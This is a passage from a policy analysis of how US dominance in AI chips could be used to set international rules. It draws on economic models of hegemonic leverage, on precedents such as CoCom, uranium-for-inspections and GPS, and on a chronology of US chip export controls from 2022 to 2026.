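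Part of the trouble is that countries don't coordinate their defences against the dominant supplier. Each government weighs its own security against its own losses and ignores the damage to others. A country that leaves the global service makes it a little less useful to those that stay, so they have less to lose by leaving too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They acknowledge that a complete break is an extreme result of their simple model. In the general version, countries tend to move away from whatever the dominant supplier controls, without necessarily giving it up.

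A hegemon can gain by committing to take less. Suppose a country's banks make 100 with access to the hegemon's service and 60 without it, so the hegemon can demand 40. If the government bans the service in advance and builds up a domestic one, its banks can make 70 alone, so it does this and the hegemon gets nothing. But if the hegemon commits to take no more than 20, the country keeps 80 by staying, which beats 70, and the hegemon gets 20. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a commitment to take a small enough fraction of V makes both the hegemon and the other countries better off than no commitment, even if the rule restricts only the hegemon.

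This is the strongest economic reason for a dominant supplier to restrain itself, and it does not depend on goodwill. However, the model assumes that the hegemon can make a binding promise, without specifying how. Ikenberry's institutions are one way, and the *Comment* also describes the postwar order's multilateral bodies as commitment devices. Clayton and colleagues suggest that so many countries are now trying to reduce their dependence partly because Xi Jinping's China and Donald Trump's United States are both less committed to the old international rules. That is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation and do not test it.

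AI chips resemble the model's payment service in some ways. Designing a chip and building a factory cost an enormous amount before the first sale, and programmers write more software for chips that many people use. Chinese chips should also improve as Chinese developers use them. But the model assumes that every country has a domestic alternative to fall back on, and most countries have none for chips. Malaysia's V° would have to come from Chinese chips, older American ones or models that other people had trained. The prediction about building at home therefore fits China much better than it fits most buyers, whose equivalent of a domestic alternative is a second foreign supplier.

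The model also treats whatever the hegemon demands as a loss to the target. That seems right for money or a promise to avoid Huawei, but a country required to secure AI model weights against theft may itself benefit from complying, especially if others comply too. Such rules need less coercion, so they are less likely to set off the escape that the model describes.

Companies and their governments may also judge a supplier's demand differently. In related work, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a hegemon can gain by pressuring firms directly, because a firm considers the harm that compliance will do to it but not the full harm to its country. A data-centre company that needs chips next month might agree to terms that its government would reject. The supplier gets better terms, but the government may well decide to reduce its companies' dependence on that supplier once it discovers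 what they signed.

### Illustration: what a second supplier is worth

The same authors have a formula for how much damage a cutoff would do. Suppose a country buys AI hardware from several foreign suppliers and spends a share s of the total on the dominant one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. A higher number means easier replacement. If σ stays constant and is greater than 1, the price index P of the whole basket satisfies

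P^(1−σ) = the sum of one term for each supplier.

The dominant supplier's term makes up a share s of that sum. If it stops selling, only (1−s) of the sum remains, and the price index is multiplied by

(1−s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

The index rises because the buyer has to spend more to get the same usefulness from a poorer selection, even if the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices. The values of s and σ below are illustrations, not estimates for AI chips.

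| Share bought from the dominant supplier | Cost of the basket after a cutoff, σ = 3 | Cost of the basket after a cutoff, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.00 times | 2.51 times |
| 90% | 3.16 times | 1.58 times |
| 80% | 2.24 times | 1.38 times |
| 70% | 1.83 times | 1.27 times |
| 50% | 1.41 times | 1.15 times |

With σ = 3, a buyer that reduces its share from 90 to 70 percent cuts the multiplier from 3.16 to 1.83. By moving a fifth of its spending, it removes more than three-fifths of the extra cost of a cutoff. Moving another fifth, from 70 to 50 percent, helps much less, which suggests that the first steps are the most valuable. Hirschman called spreading trade "an elementary defensive principle" for small countries. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical inputs while keeping most of their trade with the hegemon.

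How easily buyers can replace a supplier matters just as much. If the elasticity of substitution is 6, losing a supplier with 90 percent of the basket raises the basket's cost by 58 percent, which is unpleasant but not crippling. For financial services, Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of only 1.78. At that value, losing a supplier with 90 percent of the basket raises its cost to about 19 times the original level, and losing one with 80 percent raises it to about 8 times. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that many countries import, and regard this as a major reason why the coalition uses financial sanctions so often. Their data are from 2019, and their categories are too broad to isolate AI chips.

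The relevant share depends on who joins the threat. If Washington can direct suppliers of 70 percent of a country's basket and its allies can direct suppliers of another 20 percent, the multiplier in the σ = 3 column rises from 1.83 to 3.16 when the allies join. A dispute with one of those allies could therefore reduce Washington's leverage by more than one would expect from the ally's market share.

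The formula covers only the cost of the foreign hardware basket. If that basket were a tenth of the buyer's total costs and the buyer kept spending the same fraction on it, multiplying its cost by 3.16 would raise total costs by about 12 percent. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can deliver as much as the buyer wants at their old prices. A second supplier that cannot expand provides less protection than its market share implies. Chinese factories have far less capacity than TSMC, so a country that lost American chips today might wait a long time for substitutes, and the damage in the first year or two could be much worse than the figures in the table.

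### Illustration: when a state accepts the rules

A government deciding whether to accept a supplier's rules has to think about future treatment as well as present terms. Let B be the benefit of access, C the cost of complying, p the chance that the supplier later abuses its position, H the harm if it does, and A the value of the best alternative. The government accepts if

B − C − pH ≥ A.

For a second illustration, suppose B = 100, C = 10, H = 60 and A = 40. If the state puts the chance of abuse at 0.5, accepting is worth 100 − 10 − 30 = 60, which is more than the 40 it would get from the alternative. If it puts the chance at 0.9, accepting is worth only 36, so it leaves. It switches at about 0.83. The state can therefore leave just because it thinks abuse has become more likely, even if the chips and the rules stay the same.

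The theories of leadership and dependence can be read as claims about different terms. Kindleberger's leader raises B by providing something others value. Ikenberry's leader lowers p. Gruber's powerful group lowers A by changing what outsiders can get. Hirschman's cautious small country tries to raise A.

The example also shows roughly how much a supplier gains from self-restraint. When p is 0.5, the state stays until its alternative is worth more than 60. If the supplier dropped its rules, so that C fell to 0, the limit would rise to 70. If it kept the rules but bound itself in a way that reduced p to 0.1, the limit would rise to 84. In this example, a trustworthy supplier can keep its rules and still hold its customers longer than an untrustworthy supplier that has no rules. Different numbers could reverse the result. If H were only 10, for instance, dropping the rules would do more to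 keep customers than lowering p.

Real governments can revise their choice later, and the terms affect one another. A state that accepts the rules and stops investing in alternatives may find a few years later that A has fallen and H has risen. This is roughly Ereli's warning. A state that distrusts the supplier can hedge by accepting the rules now while quietly spending money to raise A. A supplier that sees only the signed agreement could easily mistake this for loyalty.

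### What changes when there are two suppliers

The basic model has only one hegemon. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a second model with two, the United States and China, which trade with each other while competing for influence over all other countries. Some countries buy from only one hegemon, but "boundary" countries buy from both, so if one cuts them off, they can still turn to the other.

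Clayton and colleagues use chip sales to China as their example. Selling the chips earns American companies money and may help them grow. But Chinese companies can use the chips to build AI products that compete with American ones around the world. Countries that can buy a decent Chinese product have less to fear from an American cutoff. In the model, the United States is more likely to restrict the sales, and to press other countries not to buy Chinese technology, if American and Chinese products are close substitutes. If the products serve largely separate purposes, both countries would rather trade and profit.

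This kind of rivalry can help the boundary countries, because each hegemon tries to attract them and so gives them a better alternative to the other. They can end up worse off if the hegemons accommodate each other. For international rules, this means competition protects weaker states from abuse but also makes it easier for them to refuse conditions. A country that dislikes an American testing requirement, for example, can ask whether a Chinese supplier would insist on one.

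A rule that the United States imposes alone gives its customers a reason to look for another supplier, but that reason disappears if China imposes the same rule. In the illustration with p = 0.9, the state left the American system because 36 was less than 40. If the alternative supplier imposed the same testing rule at the same cost of 10, the state would stay, because the alternative would be worth only 30. The cost would be the same with either supplier, so it would not affect which one the state chooses. An embargo on China cannot work this way, because China will not help enforce it.

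## What happened when earlier technology monopolies were used to set rules?

The United States has used near-monopolies on important technologies to set rules for other countries before. From 1950 it and its allies kept advanced goods from the communist world through a committee called CoCom. From the mid-1950s it sold enriched uranium to countries that accepted inspections. Until 2000 it decided how accurately civilians could navigate with GPS, its satellite positioning system. CoCom was an embargo, so it resembles American chip policy towards China. The uranium trade is a closer precedent for using access to a technology to influence how other countries behave.

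### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO and Japan. The members never signed a treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) says they most likely had a gentlemen's agreement to apply whatever restrictions they adopted unanimously, and that each enforced them through its own law. They kept the proceedings secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if the embargo had become a public issue at home.

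American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under American law, countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc risked losing their aid, though no president cut it off for that reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Yet CoCom lasted until 1994, so its members must have had other reasons to stay. They shared an enemy, and the committee was also useful in smaller ways. Japan, for instance, could cite the embargo list when it wanted to refuse a Chinese or Soviet request for strategic equipment.

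In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) treat CoCom as a warning about today's chip controls. They argue that narrow controls tend to grow because civilian and military technology overlap, presidents use export bans to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians fear looking soft. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers.

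The length of CoCom's embargo list only partly supports this argument. The Office of Technology Assessment gives estimates of 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. But the list had fallen to 118 items by July 1958, and it stayed at around 150 to 160 from 1965 to 1976. These counts are a rough guide, since one item can cover a whole class of computers. The European members had pressed for a shorter list, and the unanimity rule let any of them block an addition. The United States' own list, which didn't need other countries' agreement, was longer. Controls therefore seem most likely to expand where allies have no veto, and allies have no veto over the American chip controls.

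Members could also ask permission to sell a listed item. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Rejections were rare, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. But American companies, which led the world in computers, accounted for about half of all requests. Lind and Mastanduno think this weakened discipline, since other governments asked for more exceptions when the United States did.

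### Evasion

Soviet agencies obtained a great deal of Western technology without permission. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to steal it. In 1981 a KGB officer gave the West documents about this effort, which a panel of the US National Academies later used in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*. According to the documents, the programme met more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry between 1976 and 1980, and about 70 percent of the items it acquired were under Western export controls. The officials who wrote them may have exaggerated their success, but there is plenty of other evidence. For example, the West German dealer Richard Mueller at one point had more than 75 companies through which he bought computers and chipmaking equipment for the Soviet bloc.

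The most notorious breach took place in late 1983 and early 1984, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union several high-precision milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were breaking the rules by selling similar machines. In 1988 Congress passed a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

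The machines cost only $17 million, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, but a few of them mattered so much because they could produce propellers for years. A 1987 National Academies panel thought the Soviet Union would usually gain little from acquiring a few advanced chips, because copying a chip requires the whole manufacturing process behind it. AI hardware probably follows the same pattern. A smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power, and frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for as long as its owner can keep it running.

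By 1990 the Soviet Union had less need for spies. It got most of its foreign technology by diverting goods through countries outside CoCom or buying them there legally. Personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea were easy to buy, and CoCom stopped restricting most personal computers that year.

### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union remained behind in most technologies, but American estimates of the gap vary widely, even for the same industry at about the same time.

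| Date | Technology | Estimated Soviet lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years | Lind and Mastanduno |
| 1983 | Technology available for future weapons | About 5 years | CIA |
| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years | Lind and Mastanduno |
| 1986 | Semiconductors | 8 to 9 years | Merton |
| 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5 to 10 years | National Academies |
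| 1990 | Most key technologies | At least 5 to 10 years | National Academies |

The 1983 figure comes from an intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, which concluded that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies. The two Lind and Mastanduno figures are Defense Department calculations, which imply that Soviet acquisitions halved the American lead in a decade. The National Academies panels found no such narrowing.

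The embargo did not necessarily cause the gap. The CIA report behind the 1986 figure called export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet management. Installing new equipment could make factory managers miss their quotas. Merton cites a 1975 survey that found 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* reports that some officials restricted access to computers because they feared opponents of the regime might use them.

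Other evidence suggests that CoCom had an effect. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A Foreign Policy article summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) argues that the Soviets never fully got round CoCom, while Russia now gets Western electronics easily. Merton adds that the Soviet government lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that they did it some harm.

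The Pentagon's attempts to measure the benefit are less convincing. It estimated that without controls the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would need to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the National Academies panel questioned these numbers and that the Pentagon declined to provide the data behind them.

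CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union by a few years in some fields, partly because the Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it did obtain. Lind and Mastanduno expect much less from controls on China, whose companies have been very good at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. That seems right, but the comparison covers only an embargo's effect on its target. A country can fail to stop its rival and still persuade its allies to keep common rules.

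### Disputes with allies, and a weaker successor

CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when the United States mostly accepted the narrower list of restricted exports that its allies wanted. The worst dispute came after the Polish government declared martial law in 1981. The United States banned both American and European companies from exporting equipment for a gas pipeline that Western Europe was building with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Washington's closest allies, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts despite the ban, and the Soviet Union hardly suffered.

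The allies thus generally complied with restrictions they could veto, and openly defied one that Washington imposed on them. The MATCH Act, which sets a deadline for the Dutch and Japanese, would repeat the pipeline ban's approach. It might work better, because chipmakers find American technology harder to replace than pipeline builders did, but the allies also have more to lose. Lind and Mastanduno point out that trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

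CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, brought in Russia and other former targets. It now has 42 members, but China is not one of them. Members maintain a common list of sensitive goods and tell each other about certain exports and refusals, but each decides for itself what to license. The current list includes lithography machines and some semiconductors, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

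Wassenaar also decides by consensus, so Russia can now block new controls aimed at itself. In September 2025 the European Commission responded by adding chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits and quantum technology to the EU's own control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The United States had already acted outside Wassenaar in 2024, when it eased licensing of 24 technologies for countries with equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counted eleven qualifying countries. Wassenaar still updates its lists, most recently in December 2025.

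CoCom left behind a shared list of controlled goods and national licensing systems, but no shared obligation to refuse a sale. Its members had agreed on one enemy, and once it was gone they had no common view of whom to restrict. An embargo on China would face the same problem if relations improved. Still, CoCom lasted 44 years, under ten American presidents from both parties.

### Enriched uranium in return for inspections

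Most nuclear power stations need uranium in which the share of one rare isotope has been raised from under 1 percent to a few percent. The enrichment plants that do this can also produce the much more concentrated uranium used in bombs. SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts* describes how the United States tried to use its lead in enrichment to control the spread of nuclear weapons.

The United States first tried to keep its nuclear technology secret. In 1946 Congress prohibited sharing it, even with Britain, and the government secretly tried to gain control of all the world's usable uranium. The government gave up when uranium turned out to be far more common than it had thought. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

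In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to help other countries develop nuclear energy through a programme called Atoms for Peace. Countries that accepted American fuel or equipment had to promise to use it peacefully and let American inspectors check, under a system known as safeguards. Washington kept its enrichment technology secret, partly because a country with its own plant would no longer need American fuel. This was an access rule designed to enforce a conduct rule, and O'Keefe and Winter-Levy want the United States to do roughly the same with chips.

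The United States also used low prices to discourage competitors. When six European countries considered building a joint enrichment plant in the 1950s, the United States offered them plenty of cheap enriched uranium from plants that produced more than its military needed. The project stalled. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant supplier can act in a similar way by subsidising its service to keep customers from building alternatives.

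Many countries accepted the inspections, but France did not want to depend on the United States. It asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant in 1954, but Britain dropped out after the United States objected. When General de Gaulle came to power in 1958, he rejected a joint plan with West Germany and Italy. In 1960 France decided to build a plant alone, at great expense, and the plant produced uranium for the first French hydrogen bomb in 1968. The Soviet Union helped China build an enrichment plant, then withdrew its assistance in 1959. China finished the plant and used the uranium in its first bomb in 1964. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a government that wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to pay for its own plant.

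### How the uranium monopoly ended

Commercial competitors took longer to appear. In 1960 the United States classified its research on gas centrifuges, a newer enrichment method, and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify theirs. The three countries kept developing centrifuges and in 1970 founded Urenco to run joint enrichment plants. France set up a second company, Eurodif, in 1973 with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to enrich uranium for France, breaking the American monopoly on sales to the West.

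In 1974 the United States stopped taking new uranium orders because its three plants had already committed all their capacity, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Its standard contract had also become stricter, with a ten-year commitment that put the risk on the customer, according to a transcript from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. A White House memo in the Ford Library warned that the country was losing orders to Russia, France and Germany, along with a dominance it wanted to keep for national security reasons.

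Urenco and Eurodif already existed when the order books closed, but the closure brought them customers, and everyone else saw the danger of relying on one seller. A dominant supplier that cannot meet demand can thus drive customers away even if it never threatens them. The same could happen with AI chips if Washington asked countries to accept conditions in return for chips that TSMC had no capacity to make.

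Competition initially weakened the rules. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Brazil and Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. SIPRI notes that safeguards and other conditions had become part of the competition for contracts. India had already shown the danger in 1974, when it set off a nuclear explosion using material from an uninspected reactor.

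The United States asked France and West Germany to cancel the sales. When they refused, it turned to the buyers. South Korea and Taiwan, which had an option to buy a French plant, both relied on the United States for their defence and gave up their plans. Pakistan and Brazil resisted. By this time American influence depended more on military protection than on supplying enriched uranium.

An agreement between the competing suppliers helped most. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and by 1976 this new Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 members. Despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted stricter rules, while France, West Germany and Japan resisted them. The export guidelines the group agreed on in 1976 were voluntary, and France and West Germany exempted sales they had already agreed to, but both stopped offering new reprocessing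 plants. The agreement left buyers who disliked the shared conditions with fewer alternative suppliers.

### Monopoly or institutions?

Responsibility for inspections also moved from the supplier to an international body. The NPT took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their obligations no longer depended on who had sold them fuel. The rival suppliers were inspected too. Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, inspected Urenco's plants, and from 1977 the IAEA checked Euratom's work.

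A 1978 U.S. law went further, requiring most customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those with no American equipment or fuel. It also gave governments two years to renegotiate existing agreements. Other countries protested, and SIPRI describes such unilateral measures as only partly successful. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same inspection requirement in 1992 and later made an exception for India.

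The United States lost its dominance of uranium enrichment long ago. The American enrichment company's last large-scale operations ended in 2013, according to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival*. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* puts the Russian state company's share of the world market at about 40 percent. Sobalvarro (2025) expects American plants to meet only 30 to 35 percent of the country's needs by 2028. The NPT, IAEA inspections and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have survived the loss of that dominance.

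It seems that the monopoly got inspections started and later institutions sustained them. The monopoly allowed the United States to insist on safeguards before any international body could, and by 1970 many governments were used to them. SIPRI judges that secrecy about enrichment delayed its spread to other countries but did not stop it. The delay was probably useful, because the NPT was in force before most commercial competition arrived.

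However, the nuclear institutions had support that AI rules may lack. Almost every government could see why it would not want its neighbours to have nuclear weapons, and both superpowers agreed. The rules also did not bind the suppliers equally. By 1980, nobody had ever inspected the older type of enrichment plant in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France. The nuclear rules therefore failed the fourth test of a durable rule, yet they survived new suppliers and changes of government. That may have been possible because the NPT allowed only five states to have nuclear weapons and most of the others had no immediate plans to build them. Many more countries hope to develop advanced AI.

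In an international study of the nuclear fuel industry that involved 46 countries between 1978 and 1980, the working group on enrichment argued that countries would have less reason to build their own enrichment plants if they could buy from several suppliers. This contradicts the assumption behind Atoms for Peace that dependence on one supplier keeps buyers under control. Both views are partly right. Having several suppliers can make a buyer feel secure without letting it escape the rules, provided they all apply the same conditions. If their conditions differ, the buyer can avoid the rules, as happened in 1975.

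### Satellite navigation

The American military built GPS and lets civilians everywhere use it free of charge. It used to deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces received a precise one. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved as much as tenfold. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the ability to degrade the civilian signal in this way.

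The European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 and began offering services in 2016. China completed worldwide coverage with BeiDou in 2020. Both wanted a system that the American military could not switch off or degrade in a crisis, so a better GPS signal did not address their main concern. A chip supplier could make the same mistake by offering better chips to a country that mostly fears losing access.

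The GPS monopoly produced few rules about how people should use GPS, so there were few that could outlast it. The main international rule came from a 2004 agreement between the United States and the EU, which was developing Galileo, a future rival to GPS. They agreed to keep the two systems from interfering with each other and to use a common civilian signal. Both sides benefited from compatibility, and neither had to threaten the other to get it.

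### Where AI chips differ

AI chips change much faster than the goods in these cases. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, whereas an enrichment plant can run for decades. A supplier of reactor fuel has leverage because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two and eventually has to shut down without it. A chip supplier has less leverage over the use of chips it has already delivered, which work for years, but it keeps leverage over developers that want to stay at the frontier, because they have to keep buying. Rapid change also makes written rules go out of date. CoCom was still restricting most personal computers when they were available worldwide, and a threshold for AI chips could become obsolete much sooner.

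Private companies also own most of the relevant technology, whereas the American government owned the enrichment plants of the 1970s and could put safeguards directly into its terms of sale. It has to regulate Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft from outside, and they lose money when it forbids a sale. CoCom is the better comparison because it also depended on companies to comply. Toshiba's decision to follow its French competitors shows how quickly a company may stop complying once it believes others are cheating.

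Civilian use is much harder to separate from dangerous use with AI chips than with nuclear material. Bomb material has a higher concentration of the important isotope than reactor fuel, so inspectors can tell them apart by testing a sample. A data centre may use the same chips to recommend films, design medicines or train a frontier model. Restricting AI chips therefore does more damage to ordinary business, and governments will find it harder to agree on which uses to restrict.

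The use of chips is also hard to observe. Nuclear inspectors measure how much material enters and leaves a plant, and investigate if some is missing. Counting the chips in a data centre would not reveal a training run, because training doesn't use them up. The owner can also copy the resulting model and send it abroad over the internet. An AI agreement based on nuclear safeguards would need some other record of what the chips have done.

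## Have United States chip controls been stable and enforceable?

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and presidents from both parties have kept this rule. But the government has changed which chips it will license for China and which other countries need licences. There is no reliable public count of the chips that reach China without permission.

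### Ten changes in four years

The October 2022 rule covered AI and supercomputer chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) revised it to further restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. The revisions kept the licence requirement for all of China and extended it to Chinese-owned companies in other countries (The National Law Review, 2023). In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs interpreted as an attempt to close loopholes.

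Each of these rules made it harder for China to obtain advanced computing. From 2025 the changes went in both directions.

| Date | Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | National security |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, including on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Slow China's military modernisation |
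| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Restrict China's access to cutting-edge technology |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and caps for most countries | Prevent diversion and misuse |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip going to China | Keep it out of supercomputers and military projects |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Burdens on industry, tension with partners |
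| July 2025 | Officials promise to license the H20 | Bargaining in trade talks |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to China for a 25% fee | Reduce demand for Chinese chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Secure the benefits of American leadership in AI |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applies | Questions from exporters |
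| November 2026 | BIS formally replaces the Diffusion Rule | Prevent diversion and the use of foreign data centres to avoid controls |

### The Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide order based on chip supply. BIS published it in the last week of the Biden administration and gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

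The top tier contained 18 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and chips could generally go there without restriction. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 25 embargoed destinations, most importantly China, and exports to all of them were effectively prohibited. All other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS would approve exports only up to a cap.

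Each buyer in an eligible country could order up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The limit equals roughly 740 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far too few for frontier training.

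For larger projects, a company could apply to become a "validated end user", meaning that BIS had approved its data centres in advance. A company with the universal version of this status could build in many countries, within limits on where it placed its AI computing power. The national version had a cap for each country, and both versions had security conditions. BIS would also consider the security measures a buyer had agreed to when deciding on ordinary licence applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025).

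The rule also controlled model weights, which no American export rule had done before, because a cap on chips achieves little if a rival can copy the finished model. It covered only the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, so open-weight models could still spread freely. Exporting the covered weights would require a licence, and the recipient would have to store them under strict security conditions. An extended foreign direct product rule applied this control worldwide.

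This was mainly an access rule, but the security conditions were a limited kind of conduct rule. A company that wanted many chips had to protect its data centres, whatever it planned to train in them. The conditions covered theft and diversion, but not whether a model was safe to release.

BIS argued that earlier controls left many countries uncovered, so a buyer in one of them could pass chips on to China. It also presented the rule as a way for countries and companies that accepted the security conditions to get access to the most advanced American models and to large clusters of chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, while several prominent technology firms complained that it hurt American business without solving the security problem. Later events suggest BIS was at least right about the gap. In November 2026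 the Trump administration began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk of diversion there.

The tiers were harder to defend. The top tier had only 18 countries, so it left out some of the EU's 27 members, even though Rhodium's researchers count the whole EU among the partners that give the American bloc its strength in semiconductors. An industry source had warned Winter-Levy about a public "trustometer", and the rule came close to being one. Middle-tier governments also had no guarantee that Washington would not lower their caps later. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant supplier can keep its customers by committing to take less from them, but the Diffusion Rule placed many obligations on buyers and very few on the United States.

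BIS announced on May 13, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody can know whether the middle tier would have complied. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether other countries will accept chips with conditions attached.

The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 is narrower. Chip exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule adds five countries. It removes the tiers, the control on model weights and the special status for trusted data centres. In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company don't need a licence if suppliers file monthly reports, as National Law Review explains. Microsoft could therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could. The Diffusion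 Rule had offered foreign companies a standard route to large numbers of chips in return for good security, and the new rule removes most of that offer.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for those sales. Nvidia had no grace period to fill existing orders and wrote off $4.5 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

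Three months later the government promised to grant the licences. Trump's team had insisted during trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called it "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", as Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China after US export nod*. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government a share of their chip sales in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, warned that this would give the government an incentive to approve sales (Semafor, *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips*, 2025).

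In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The government would take a 25 percent cut, and Nvidia's newest designs would stay off limits. Trump said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so help American companies stay ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). His administration argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)), but Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described the H200 as one generation behind and fully capable of training modern AI models.

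Trump's argument assumes that China has a serious domestic alternative. The House Select Committee on China (2025) thought that alternative was exaggerated, because analysts had found that critical parts of Huawei's leading AI chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. If Chinese factories can make good substitutes in large numbers, refusing to sell H200s mostly sends customers to Huawei, but if not, selling them mostly gives Chinese developers computing power they would otherwise lack.

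### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned Trump's announcement into a rule in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny applications to sell such chips to China. Under the new rule, it would consider applications individually if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists further conditions.

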